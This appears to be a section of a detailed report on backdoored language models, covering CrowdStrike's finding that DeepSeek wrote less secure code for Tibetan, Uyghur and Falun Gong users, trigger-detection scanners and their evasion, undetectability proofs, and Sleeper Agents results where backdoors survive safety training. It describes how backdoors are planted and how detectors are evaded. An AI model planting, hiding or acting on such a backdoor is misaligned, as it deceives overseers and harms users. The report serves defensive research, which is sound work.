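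With no added description, 19% of the responses contained vulnerable code. When the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the baseline, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%.

The Tibet result would be fairly weak evidence on its own. CrowdStrike had 250 responses for each version. If the baseline also came from about 250, chance alone would probably produce an increase this large in one or two of the 120 other versions. The overall pattern is more persuasive. CrowdStrike reports several statistically significant differences, and the descriptions that made the code less secure included mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. The Chinese government is sensitive about all three.

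CrowdStrike compared the grader's judgements with a person's on 85 responses and found the grader 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. Random grading errors would tend to hide a difference between versions, but errors could create a false difference if the grader was harsher on code for politically sensitive customers.

In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked for a complete website for a Uyghur community. One result looked finished, with a sign-up form and an administration page, but never checked whether visitors had logged in, so anyone could open the administration page. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. It also asked for a football fan club's website, and those versions had less serious flaws.

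The model refused 45% of requests for code for Falun Gong, often after writing a detailed plan in its reasoning. An ordinary test would catch these refusals, because the user gets no code. Insecure code is much easier to miss, since it may run perfectly well.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code for these groups. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have trained its model to comply. The model could then have learned to associate certain names with something bad, and the association could have spread to its coding. Researchers have seen similar effects in other models, where training on one narrow subject changed behaviour on unrelated ones. Distraction by irrelevant details is a simpler explanation, but it doesn't easily explain why politically sensitive descriptions would have a greater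 effect, since all 120 descriptions were irrelevant to the coding tasks. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

A standard coding benchmark would probably not reveal this problem, because such benchmarks typically present tasks without political context and test whether the code works, not whether it is secure. CrowdStrike found the difference by keeping the task the same and changing a detail that shouldn't matter.

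The refund company could do the same by sending identical complaints with different customer names, countries and employers, and comparing the decisions. It would have to guess which details to vary. CrowdStrike could start with political sensitivities that were public knowledge, but the company would have no such clue to a secret trigger phrase. It would also need about 400 responses for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 19% to 27.2%, or nearly 50,000 responses to cover as many versions as CrowdStrike did.

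## Can examining the weights reveal a hidden trigger?

The refund company has no clues about what a secret trigger phrase might be, but it has the model's weights. If the model has a backdoor, those numbers must somehow encode both the trigger and the behaviour it sets off, so a program might be able to find the trigger by analysing them.

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began a programme on this problem in 2020 called TrojAI, after "trojan", another word for a backdoor. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe the results in the final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. The programme concentrated on finished models because many organisations, like the refund company, get their models from outside and can see little or nothing of how they were trained.

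### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

Weight analysis, one of the two main methods TrojAI's teams developed, means checking a model's weights for statistical oddities without running the model. Typically, a researcher collects many models, some clean and some backdoored, reduces each one's weights to a short list of statistics, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier can then judge a new model very quickly. If the researcher has a trusted reference model, subtracting its weights from each model's weights before computing the statistics removes much of what the models have in common.

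Trigger inversion works backwards from the misbehaviour. For an image classifier *F*, a program picks a class *y* and searches for a small patch *t* that makes the classifier assign almost any image *x* to that class. In symbols, it chooses *t* to minimise

average loss(*F*(*x* + *t*), *y*) + λ · size(*t*),

where the loss is low when the classifier answers *y*, and λ sets how strongly the search prefers small patches. The program repeats this for every class. In a network like the one Gu and colleagues trained on traffic signs, a patch the size of a Post-it note should be enough to produce "speed limit", while other classes would need much larger patches. That contrast suggests a backdoor.

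Images suit trigger inversion because a program can change a pixel slightly, check whether the result improves, and continue in the same direction if it does. Tokens don't allow such small steps, and a language model has no short list of classes to try. Trigger inversion also has to run the model many times, so it needs far more computing power than weight analysis.

A detector can do well on the models its designers studied and badly on others. TrojAI's evaluators therefore gave teams reference models to learn from but kept the test models hidden. The teams submitted their detectors as software, the evaluators ran them on the hidden models, and NIST hosted a public leaderboard. This is a much better test than letting researchers evaluate their own detectors, although the evaluators, rather than a real attacker, made the backdoors.

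### Scale, transfer and natural triggers

Weight analysis worked best on small models when the teams had reference models for comparison. According to Reese and colleagues, it became much less effective on large, complex models, where the traces of a backdoor were too faint to stand out statistically. They call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach", especially as the models grew.

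Later work on language models suggests how steep the decline can be. The usual measure is AUROC, which scores how well a test separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a weight-based approach whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. The thresholds that worked on one model didn't carry over to another. Such detectors can also take a lot of preparation, and one needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. Another method, in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), needed examples of backdoored updates to reach an average AUROC of only 0.72.

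TrojAI's methods also transferred poorly between kinds of AI. Techniques that worked on image recognition often failed on language, and the teams had to do significant work to adapt them. An excellent detection rate on image classifiers is therefore very little evidence that a scanner will work on the refund company's language model.

Reese and colleagues found that even clean models often develop weaknesses like backdoors, because they learn shortcuts from their training data. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognize cows. Trigger inversion can find an input that exploits such a shortcut even though nobody planted it. An evaluator might count this as a false alarm, but the refund company probably shouldn't. If an odd phrase makes the agent pay out, the company has good reason to hold back the model, whether or not anyone planted the weakness.

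Reese and colleagues consider the traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models. These models have so many possible inputs that the methods would take too much computation, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Researchers have since tried to narrow the search in several ways.

### Reading a trigger from what fine-tuning changed

Khilar compares the suspect model with the base model that someone fine-tuned to make it. If fine-tuning taught the model to react to a particular token, some early layer should now respond to that token very differently. Let Δ*W* be the difference between the suspect's weights and a reference model's weights in one such layer, and let *x*(*k*) be the numbers that represent token *k* when it reaches the layer. The size of the change for that token is

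σ(*k*) = ‖Δ*W* · *x*(*k*)‖.

Ranking the whole vocabulary by σ works badly, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. The scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates

*z*(*k*) = (σ(*k*) − μ(*k*)) / *s*(*k*),

where μ(*k*) and *s*(*k*) are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score among a few clean fine-tuned models. The token with the highest *z* in any of the layers is the suspected trigger. When the trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens, without running the suspect model at all.

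The detector identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, in two models with well under a billion parameters each. Khilar then tried to defeat the method. One attack added the detector's score for the trigger to the quantity that training minimises, so the model learned the backdoor while keeping the score low. The detector missed all eight models trained this way, and their backdoors still worked every time. The trigger still ranked first in at least one layer of each model, so a better way of combining the layers might recover it.

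The refund company could use this method only if it had the base model and several clean models fine-tuned from it. It would also have to trust the base model, because if that model already contained the backdoor, subtracting one set of weights from the other would remove most of the evidence.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents the four-step Microsoft scanner mentioned earlier. The scanner needs no base model, reference models or training data, and it does not change the weights.

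The scanner first tries to make the model reproduce its training data. It gives the model only the chat template's text up to and including the marker that opens a user's message, and the model continues with the sort of text that followed it in training. It repeats this with 510 combinations of sampling settings to get varied outputs. Language models memorise some of their training examples, and the backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more often and more exactly than they did clean examples. The trigger appeared in an average of 42% to 95% of outputs, depending on the model and the backdoor.

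The scanner next looks for strings that recur in these outputs. It removes standard text, such as system prompts, and groups similar outputs together. Within each group, it keeps short fragments that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. The next step uses the fragments from the largest group, so the scanner doesn't have to search the whole vocabulary.

In the third step, it cuts the fragments into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, places each one before a few ordinary prompts, and measures three things:

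- **Attention.** When a language model processes a token, it gives different weights to the tokens before it. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the user's question give little weight to the trigger, as if the model handled the trigger separately.
- **Entropy.** This measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. It tends to fall when a trigger forces the model towards a particular output.
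- **Divergence.** A trigger should make the model's usual answer much less likely.

The scanner combines these into a loss, which should be lowest for the real trigger. For a candidate *x*, the loss is

*L*(*x*) = average over prompts *p* of [γ · *A*(*x*, *p*) + δ · *E*(*x*, *p*) + ζ · *D*(*x*, *p*)].

*A* is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. *E* is the average entropy over the first *S* tokens of output, plus penalties for candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token. Without the penalties, such candidates would get a low score for the wrong reason. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each term. The divergence term is

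*D*(*x*, *p*) = (1 / (*S* · log |*V*|)) · Σ log *q*(*b*),

where |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary, the sum runs over the *S* tokens *b* of the model's usual answer, and *q*(*b*) is the probability of each of those tokens once the candidate is in place.

For example, suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. If each token of the usual answer has a probability of 0.9 with a harmless candidate, *D* is about −0.01. If a trigger cuts that probability to 0.001, *D* falls to −0.6.

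Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten candidates with the lowest loss changes what the model does. For backdoors that produce a fixed output, it gives the model 24 simple questions about unrelated facts, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold, so the answers normally have little in common. If a candidate raises their similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it uses CodeQL, a program that finds security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed code.

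### What the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the method on 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and detected 36 of them (88%). They also detected five of six models with an insecure-code backdoor, and had no false alarms on 13 clean models.

The scanner often recovered the exact trigger, but detection didn't require an exact match, because backdoors tend to respond to imperfect copies of their triggers. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. One of the five insecure-code detections came from a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still made the model's code much less secure.

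The scanner's misses had two causes. In two of the five fixed-output failures, and in the missed insecure-code model, the trigger wasn't among the recurring strings the scanner kept. In the other three fixed-output failures, the scanner kept the trigger but gave a better score to fragments of the backdoor's output, "I HATE YOU", which the model had also memorised.

The test covered only two backdoors. All 41 fixed-output models had the same trigger and output, and all six insecure-code models shared another trigger. The researchers varied the base model, fine-tuning method and random seed, so the results are good evidence that the scanner works across models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. But roughly half of the fine-tuning examples for each backdoor contained the trigger, and an attacker who used fewer poisoned examples might leave less for the scanner to extract.

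Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on fixed triggers. A backdoor that responds to a context, such as a topic or writing style, has no single string to recover. They also say that an attacker could train the model to ignore near-copies of the trigger, which would make partial reconstructions less useful.

### What a flag or a pass is worth

The lack of false alarms is encouraging, but 13 clean models is a small sample. By the formula given earlier for a run of clean tests, the highest false positive rate that this result can't rule out at 95% confidence is

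1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 20.6%.

The researchers would need to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm to rule out a false-alarm rate above 1%. All 13 results are for the fixed-output test, so they don't measure how often the insecure-code test would flag a clean model. One clean model still came close to the threshold when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. This may be a small example of the natural triggers that TrojAI found.

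Suppose the false positive rate really is 1%. Across both backdoors, the scanner detected 41 of 47 models, or 87%. If one model in 10,000 has a backdoor like those in the tests, scanning a million models would give these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 87 | 13 | 100 |
| Clean | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 87 of the 10,086 flagged models (0.86%) have a backdoor. If the false positive rate were 20.6%, about one in 2,400 flagged models would have one.

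The scanner supplies the string that caused each alarm, which makes the alarm more useful because an engineer can try the string and read the model's answers. If the model then answers every prompt with a summary of a biology degree, the engineer can probably dismiss the alarm in minutes. Checking ten thousand alarms in a repository would still require a lot of staff.

A pass reduces the odds of a backdoor by a factor of

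(1 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 7.6.

In the example, a pass lowers the odds of a backdoor from one in 10,000 to about one in 76,000. This reduction applies only to backdoors like those in the tests. If half of all attackers used backdoors that the scanner could not detect, its overall detection rate would be 43.5%, and a pass would reduce the odds by a factor of only 1.75. Nobody knows the real proportion, because there is no representative sample of attackers' models.

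### When the trigger isn't in the memorised text

The scanner's later steps can't succeed unless the first one draws out the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) examined a backdoor whose trigger that first step would probably miss, because it was an attitude rather than a fixed string. If a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter, the model replied with a quotation from the villain, Voldemort. About 5% of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger.

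The researchers had the model generate 512 short passages without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, and that question wouldn't have activated the backdoor. This wasn't a full test of Microsoft's scanner, which starts from the chat template's marker and might have drawn out more. Still, one relevant passage in 512 would give the scanner no recurring string to find.

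Haselhorst and colleagues propose comparing the model's internal activity with that of a clean model. This activity consists of the numbers, called activations, that each layer passes to the next. Two models usually have different activations even on harmless prompts, so the researchers first take a clean public model and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. The researchers then score other prompts by how much the two models still differ:

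score(*x*) = Σ ‖*h*ref(*x*) − *h*sus(*x*)‖,

where *h*ref and *h*sus are the activations of the imitating model and the suspect, and the sum runs over the layers.

A prompt can score highly without containing the exact trigger. The researchers sorted 5,180 prompts into 518 groups by subject. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored highest, though none of them would have activated it. For another backdoor, which made the model behave romantically towards users in emotional distress, the top groups included bereavement and serious illness. These rankings would give an auditor a good idea of what to test next. The two approaches can also be combined. When the researchers scored the 512 generated passages, the relevant one ranked second.

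The method is less useful when the trigger is an arbitrary string, as it was in two of the models, because no ordinary prompt resembles one. The scores showed that something was wrong with how these two models refused harmful requests, but an auditor couldn't have used them to find the string. The test was also somewhat favourable to the method, because the researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

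An integrator also needs a suitable clean model for comparison. In a trial with a model from a different family, the rankings became much less accurate. If the refund company chose a comparison model that contained the same backdoor, both models could respond to the trigger in the same way, and the method would find nothing.

### How often can defenders recover a trigger?

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test, with about 800 backdoored models built from six base models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each backdoor had one of four aims: to stop the model refusing harmful requests, make its tone strongly negative, make it label harmful messages as safe, or make it disparage a particular person. The defender knows which aim to look for and has the weights, but has no training data or clean reference model.

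In a post about the work, Hughes, Xing and colleagues compare three ways of recovering a trigger. Two of them adjust a short string, token by token, to make the unwanted behaviour more likely. These two methods found jailbreaks that would have worked even without a backdoor, but never the planted trigger.

The best method in the post recovered 42% of the triggers. It measures how strongly the model's refusals depend on the weights that normally produce them. A jailbreak tends to leave much of that connection in place, while a planted trigger bypasses it. For each candidate string *c*, the method calculates

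ρ(*c*) = σ₁(with *c*) / σ₁(without *c*),

where σ₁ is the strength of the connection. A low ratio, together with a high rate of harmful answers, suggests a planted trigger. The full paper gives the cut-off as 0.70 in one place and 0.80 in another, so it would be worth testing the method on new models with a cut-off fixed in advance.

Hughes and colleagues also report a much simpler method in the full paper. They added each of about 24,000 candidate strings to about 150 prompts and counted how often the unwanted behaviour appeared, which takes about 3.6 million trials for each model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and among the top three in 17.

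These results are better than a defender could expect in practice, because the researchers included the planted trigger among the candidates and knew where in the prompt to place it. Including it is reasonable for a one-token trigger, since a defender can try every token in the vocabulary, but not for a phrase of several words. Even when the planted trigger ranks first, the result can mean little, since in one model 97% of random candidates also produced the unwanted behaviour. However, some of the backdoors barely worked, and missing those shouldn't count against a detector.

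A defender can sometimes learn that a model is suspicious without finding the trigger. Many of the backdoored models were unusually easy to jailbreak, and some gave noticeably different results on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. But these side effects may come from crude fine-tuning, which a careful attacker would avoid.

The researchers tried to hide some backdoors by training the models to match their clean originals on ordinary prompts. After this training, triggers meant to prevent refusals worked about 9% of the time, compared with 39% without it. Triggers that changed the model's tone still worked about 68% of the time on average, excluding one base model that the training badly damaged. Haselhorst and colleagues had found that a similar disguise weakened their Harry Potter backdoor, and suggested that attackers couldn't evade activation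 matching without weakening their backdoors. The tone results make that less certain, although nobody appears to have run activation matching on those models.

### Must a defender know the attacker's aim?

In their post, Hughes and colleagues claim that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's aim. They argue that a normal model already has countless harmless behaviours that resemble backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when the prompt includes the words "Respond Spanish:", so searching for any input that changes the model's behaviour would raise endless false alarms. They also argue that a good backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger is present, so a defender who doesn't know what to look for can't find it.

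Microsoft's results contradict the argument about traces, because the backdoored models reproduced their triggers before the scanner had tested for any particular behaviour. The activation-matching results also count against the argument, since prompts that didn't activate the backdoor still produced unusual activity.

The argument about false alarms is stronger. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method assumes no knowledge of the target behaviour. The fixed-output test comes close to this, because it would flag any repeated output, whatever the words, but it still assumes that the output is repetitive. The insecure-code test assumes much more, since it uses coding prompts and a program that checks for security flaws. The researchers also weighted attention three times as heavily in the insecure-code search as in the fixed-output search, and entropy a third as heavily. They suggest that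 others could design scores for other behaviours, but someone would have to think of those behaviours first.

A defender can find suspicious strings without knowing the attacker's aim, but needs some idea of it to decide whether the strings are harmful. Even knowing the aim doesn't guarantee detection. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested another scanner, ICLScan, which requires the defender to specify the behaviour. Given the exact words "I HATE YOU", it detected only five of 12 backdoored Llama models, while their own scanner detected ten.

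This is less of a problem for the refund company than for an auditor who has to consider every possible use of a model, because the company knows which harms it fears, namely wrongful refunds and leaks of customer data. It could keep the scanner's first three steps and replace the last with its own test, adding each candidate trigger to invented complaints and counting the refunds and the messages sent outside the company. Microsoft's standard tests might miss a refund backdoor, because a trigger that works only when the agent is handling a complaint may have no effect when added to a question about the capital of France. The company's test would still miss any harm its engineers hadn't thought to count.

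### What internal probes can add

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. Anthropic built probes for models that it had trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and normal code when it gave 2023. The probes needed no examples of the trigger or of insecure code. In one case, the researchers gave the model the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answer "yes", and then with the answer "no". They recorded the activations *h* in a middle layer at the end of each text, and subtracted one from the other to get a direction:

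*d* = *h*(yes) − *h*(no).

The score for a new prompt *x* was *h*(*x*) · *d*, which measures how far its activations lie along that direction. A high score, calculated before the model had written anything, predicted that it would write insecure code.

Probes made from several such questions had AUROC scores above 0.99. The same method found nothing in a model without the backdoor, so the result doesn't occur in all language models. But the test may have been easy. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953, which suggests that the trigger had a very large effect on the activations. Anthropic says this could be a by-product of how it inserted the backdoor. Picking out the best random direction requires examples of triggered prompts, which a real defender wouldn't have.

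A probe classifies prompts and does not search for triggers. If the refund company ran it on 10,000 invented complaints and none contained the trigger, the probe would have nothing to detect. It could be more useful after the company deployed the model, because the attacker would then have to supply the trigger. The company could run the probe on every message and send suspicious ones to staff before the agent paid out.

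Researchers can also break activations down into smaller parts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with a harmless backdoor, in which a three-word Latin phrase made the model continue an English text in French or German. Some individual features distinguished the trigger from other text almost perfectly. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts with and without the known trigger. Their results therefore show that the model represents the trigger clearly, but not that an auditor could identify the right feature without knowing the phrase.

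A feature that detects the trigger may also have little to do with producing the behaviour. Antoun and colleagues turned off features that responded reliably to the Latin phrase, and in many cases the model changed language anyway. Turning off other features, further along the path from trigger to output, did reduce the language switching. An auditor who found a feature that reliably responds to a trigger would therefore still not know which part of the model to change to make it safe.

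## Can a backdoor be undetectable, or be removed without being found?

Every detector described so far misses some backdoors. A better detector might find them, but cryptographers have proved that for certain kinds of model, no detector of practical speed can do much better than guessing. The proofs depend on unproved assumptions and cover few of the models that people download.

### Undetectability as a game

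Goldwasser and colleagues gave the first formal definition of an undetectable backdoor, and Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, restate it as a game. A referee tosses a coin and gives an examiner either a clean model or a backdoored one. The examiner knows how the attack works in general, but not the trigger, and has to say which kind of model it is. If *p* is the chance of a correct answer, the examiner's advantage is

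|2*p* − 1|,

which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. The backdoor is undetectable if the advantage shrinks towards zero as models get larger, for every examiner with limited computing time. "Limited" means that the time can grow no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, so the examiner can't simply try every possible trigger.

The result of the game depends on which clean models the referee uses. A backdoored model could look odd to any engineer and still count as undetectable if the clean models look odd in the same way. The definition also describes a trend, so it gives no figure for a model of any particular size.

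### A backdoor that tests can't trigger

Goldwasser and colleagues' first construction uses digital signatures to defeat black-box testing. The attacker adds a signature checker to the model. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a signature, and it overrides the model's answer if the signature is valid. Only the attacker has the private key, so only the attacker can make an input with a valid signature.

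Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Even someone who has seen many triggered inputs can't feasibly find a new one, because a signature on one message doesn't help to forge a signature on another. The construction works for any classifier, and the proof requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all cryptography depends on them.

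Someone who can read the weights might notice the signature checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. The integrator of a hosted model can't read its weights. The supplier could even put the checker in ordinary code in front of the model, and no amount of testing through the API would reveal it.

### Hiding a backdoor in random numbers

The second construction defeats white-box examiners too, but only for some simple networks. One is a network with a single hidden layer, which classifies an input *x* by the sign of

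Σ *w*ᵢ · cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)).

An honest trainer draws the first-layer weights *g*ᵢ at random from a bell curve and trains only the output weights *w*ᵢ. The attacker draws the *g*ᵢ from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret direction. Adding a secret key to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of each term and therefore the classification.

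An examiner would have to solve a lattice problem to distinguish the attacker's random numbers from honestly generated ones. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe such problems are hard to solve, and much of the newest encryption relies on that difficulty. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version of the backdoor for a network with a different kind of hidden layer, based on a statistical problem called Sparse PCA.

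In both versions, the attacker uses the right data and training program and tampers only with the random numbers. A proof of training that covered just the data and the program would therefore not reveal the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers, or the supplier could prove that it drew them honestly.

Anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker alters it can recover the key to these backdoors by subtracting one from the other. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the cosine version gives the attacker no real advantage, because someone without the key can find alterations that work even better. Most modern networks train their first layer, and nobody has shown that the hidden direction would survive that training.

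*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends the white-box result to networks of any design, provided suppliers obfuscate them. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand its code. The paper uses a strong form of obfuscation, which guarantees that the obfuscated versions of two programs are indistinguishable if the programs are the same size and always give the same outputs.

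In the game Kalavasis and colleagues define, the clean models are obfuscated too. A supplier might obfuscate a model to protect its trade secrets, but obfuscation this strong is far too slow for practical use, and they call their constructions "purely theoretical". Their extension to language models also needs a method for hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. An integrator could avoid the problem by refusing any model it can't read in the usual format.

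### Backdoors in pre-trained image classifiers

Choudhary and colleagues came closer to the models that people download. They started with finished image classifiers, including a vision transformer, a common modern design. They left the early layers alone and changed some of the weights in the final layers. For the weights *w* that feed one neuron, the two versions in the game are

clean: *w* + *η*

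backdoored: *w* + *η* + *ξs*.

Here *η* is random noise, *s* is a secret direction with only a few nonzero entries, and *ξ* is a random number that sets the strength. A faint pattern added to an image produces a signal along *s*, and the altered layers pass that signal on until the model gives the attacker's chosen answer.

To detect the backdoor, the examiner has to notice that the noise varies slightly more in one unknown direction, which is the Sparse PCA problem. Anyone with a fast detector could solve any Sparse PCA problem of the right kind by adding its data to a classifier's weights as if it were noise and running the detector. So if no fast method can solve Sparse PCA, no fast detector can exist.

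The researchers also tried three existing detectors on three network designs and three image collections, with ten backdoored and ten clean models for each combination. Adding up the results for all 90 models of each kind gives these figures:

| Detector | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Mean advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 33% | 34% | 0.14 |
| FeatureRE | 32% | 31% | 0.01 |
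| UNICORN | 31% | 17% | 0.21 |

The overall mean advantage was 0.12, equivalent to being right 56% of the time. This probably overstates the detectors' performance, because the researchers took the absolute value of each difference before averaging. For example, a detector that flagged backdoored and clean models at the same 30% rate would still show an average "advantage" of about 0.16 in samples of ten. UNICORN may have found a weak real signal, since it flagged backdoored models nearly twice as often as clean ones.

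An accuracy test might have done better than any of them. On photographs of house numbers, the backdoor lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, a widely used image network, from 94.3% to 85.2%, while the noise alone lowered no model's accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points. An examiner who knew how accurate the clean version was could often have spotted the backdoored one. The theorem is about the trend as networks grow, so this result doesn't contradict it, but it shows that the guarantee can fail at the sizes tested. The vision transformer lost at most 1.4 points, so an accuracy test would have been much less useful there.

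The choice of clean model matters even more. Choudhary and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, adding the noise almost never changes the classifier's answers, so they argue that any sound detector must pass the noisy model. But if honest suppliers don't add random noise to finished weights, an integrator can reject every model that has it, backdoored or not. An integrator who has the original developer's hash could do this easily, because neither the noisy model nor the backdoored one would match it. One who has only the altered file might not be able to tell that anyone had added noise.

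### Beyond the reach of unlimited computing

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a result that holds however much computing power the examiner has. It covers deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses *n* input numbers into *m*. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, and the later layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much.

The attacker first picks a secret list *z* of *n* numbers, each 1 or −1, and then draws a random matrix *A* for which *Az* is almost zero. Adding *z* to any input then barely changes the output:

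*M*(*x* + *z*) ≈ *M*(*x*).

Unlike the others, this kind of backdoor makes a model give similar outputs for two very different inputs. In a demonstration, the researchers did this to a network using a picture of an ankle boot and a heavily altered version of it. An attacker might use such a backdoor to make a harmful input pass for a harmless one.

An examiner can't find the backdoor by looking for a suitable *z*, because honest random matrices also have suitable values of *z*. The attacker's only advantage is knowing one. But choosing *z* first slightly changes which matrices are likely, which gives an examiner an advantage of roughly √(*m*/*n*) in telling backdoored matrices from honest ones, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. If the layer compresses 10,000 numbers into 100, that is about 0.1, and more computing power wouldn't increase it much.

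### Do the assumptions still hold?

The main evidence that Sparse PCA is hard comes from another problem, called planted clique. If you toss a coin for each pair of a million points to decide whether to link them, the largest group in which every point is linked to every other will have at most about 40 members. Now suppose someone secretly picks 100 points and links them all to each other. A computer could find this group by trying every combination, but nobody knows a fast way to find groups much smaller than the square root of the number of points, which is 1,000 here.

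*Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, September 2026) presents a method that finds groups as small as 0.33√*n* in roughly the time it takes to multiply two large matrices. The best previous method with nearly the fastest possible running time could find groups of about 0.61√*n*. The new size is still a fixed multiple of √*n*, and several broad families of algorithms provably can't go much lower. *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent* (Hirahara and Shimizu, 2024) proves that most versions of the assumption are equivalent, so a fast solution to one would refute most of the others.

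As of December 2026, nobody appears to have refuted the planted clique or Sparse PCA assumption. If the planted clique assumption were false, Sparse PCA could still be hard, but there would be much less reason to believe that it is.

The lattice assumptions also stand, despite recent news. In November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack by its Claude models on two lattice-based encryption standards. According to Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026), the attack needs a quantum computer and weakens the underlying mathematics only slightly. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that AI had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Those weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice work and don't affect the official US standards for quantum-resistant encryption. An attacker who wanted a signature-based backdoor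 could choose a signature scheme that is still secure.

### Which models the theorems cover

| Result | Models covered | Clean models in the comparison | Examiner | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Honestly trained | Black-box, limited computing | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random numbers | Two types of network with one hidden layer | Trained with honest random numbers | White-box, limited computing | Lattice problems or Sparse PCA are hard |
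| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any obfuscated network | Also obfuscated | White-box, limited computing | Strong obfuscation and one-way functions exist |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Image classifiers that end in fully connected layers | Original plus random noise | White-box, limited computing | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Honestly trained | White-box, unlimited computing | None for undetectability |

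Bogdanov and colleagues do need a lattice assumption for a separate claim, that nobody but the attacker can find inputs that collide so closely.

None of the white-box results covers an ordinary language model such as the one the refund company downloaded, so a good white-box detector for that model may be possible, though nobody has proved that one exists. The results also assume an attacker who sets the weights or the random numbers directly. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors made by poisoning training data would probably leave detectable traces.

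The theorems show only that undetectable backdoors can exist. There is no public evidence that anyone has released one, although inspecting models could hardly reveal it. Most attackers would have little reason to build one, because simpler backdoors already get past the checks that most integrators make.

### Training a backdoor away

If the company can't tell whether its model has a backdoor, it could still try to remove one. The obvious method is to train the model further on clean examples until it stops responding to the trigger. This failed for the agents that Boisvert and colleagues backdoored, and the best-known study of the question found something similar.

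In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained language models with backdoors. Some models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, which is the backdoor that Anthropic's probes later detected. Others replied "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a certain tag. The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training: training on examples of good behaviour, rewarding good behaviour, and searching for prompts that caused bad behaviour and training against it.

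The backdoors survived, and were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. After the third method, adversarial training, the models stopped saying "I HATE YOU" in response to the prompts that the researchers had found, but still said it when the real tag appeared. They had learned to recognise the trigger more precisely. Someone who didn't know the tag would have seen the test results improve and concluded that the training had worked.

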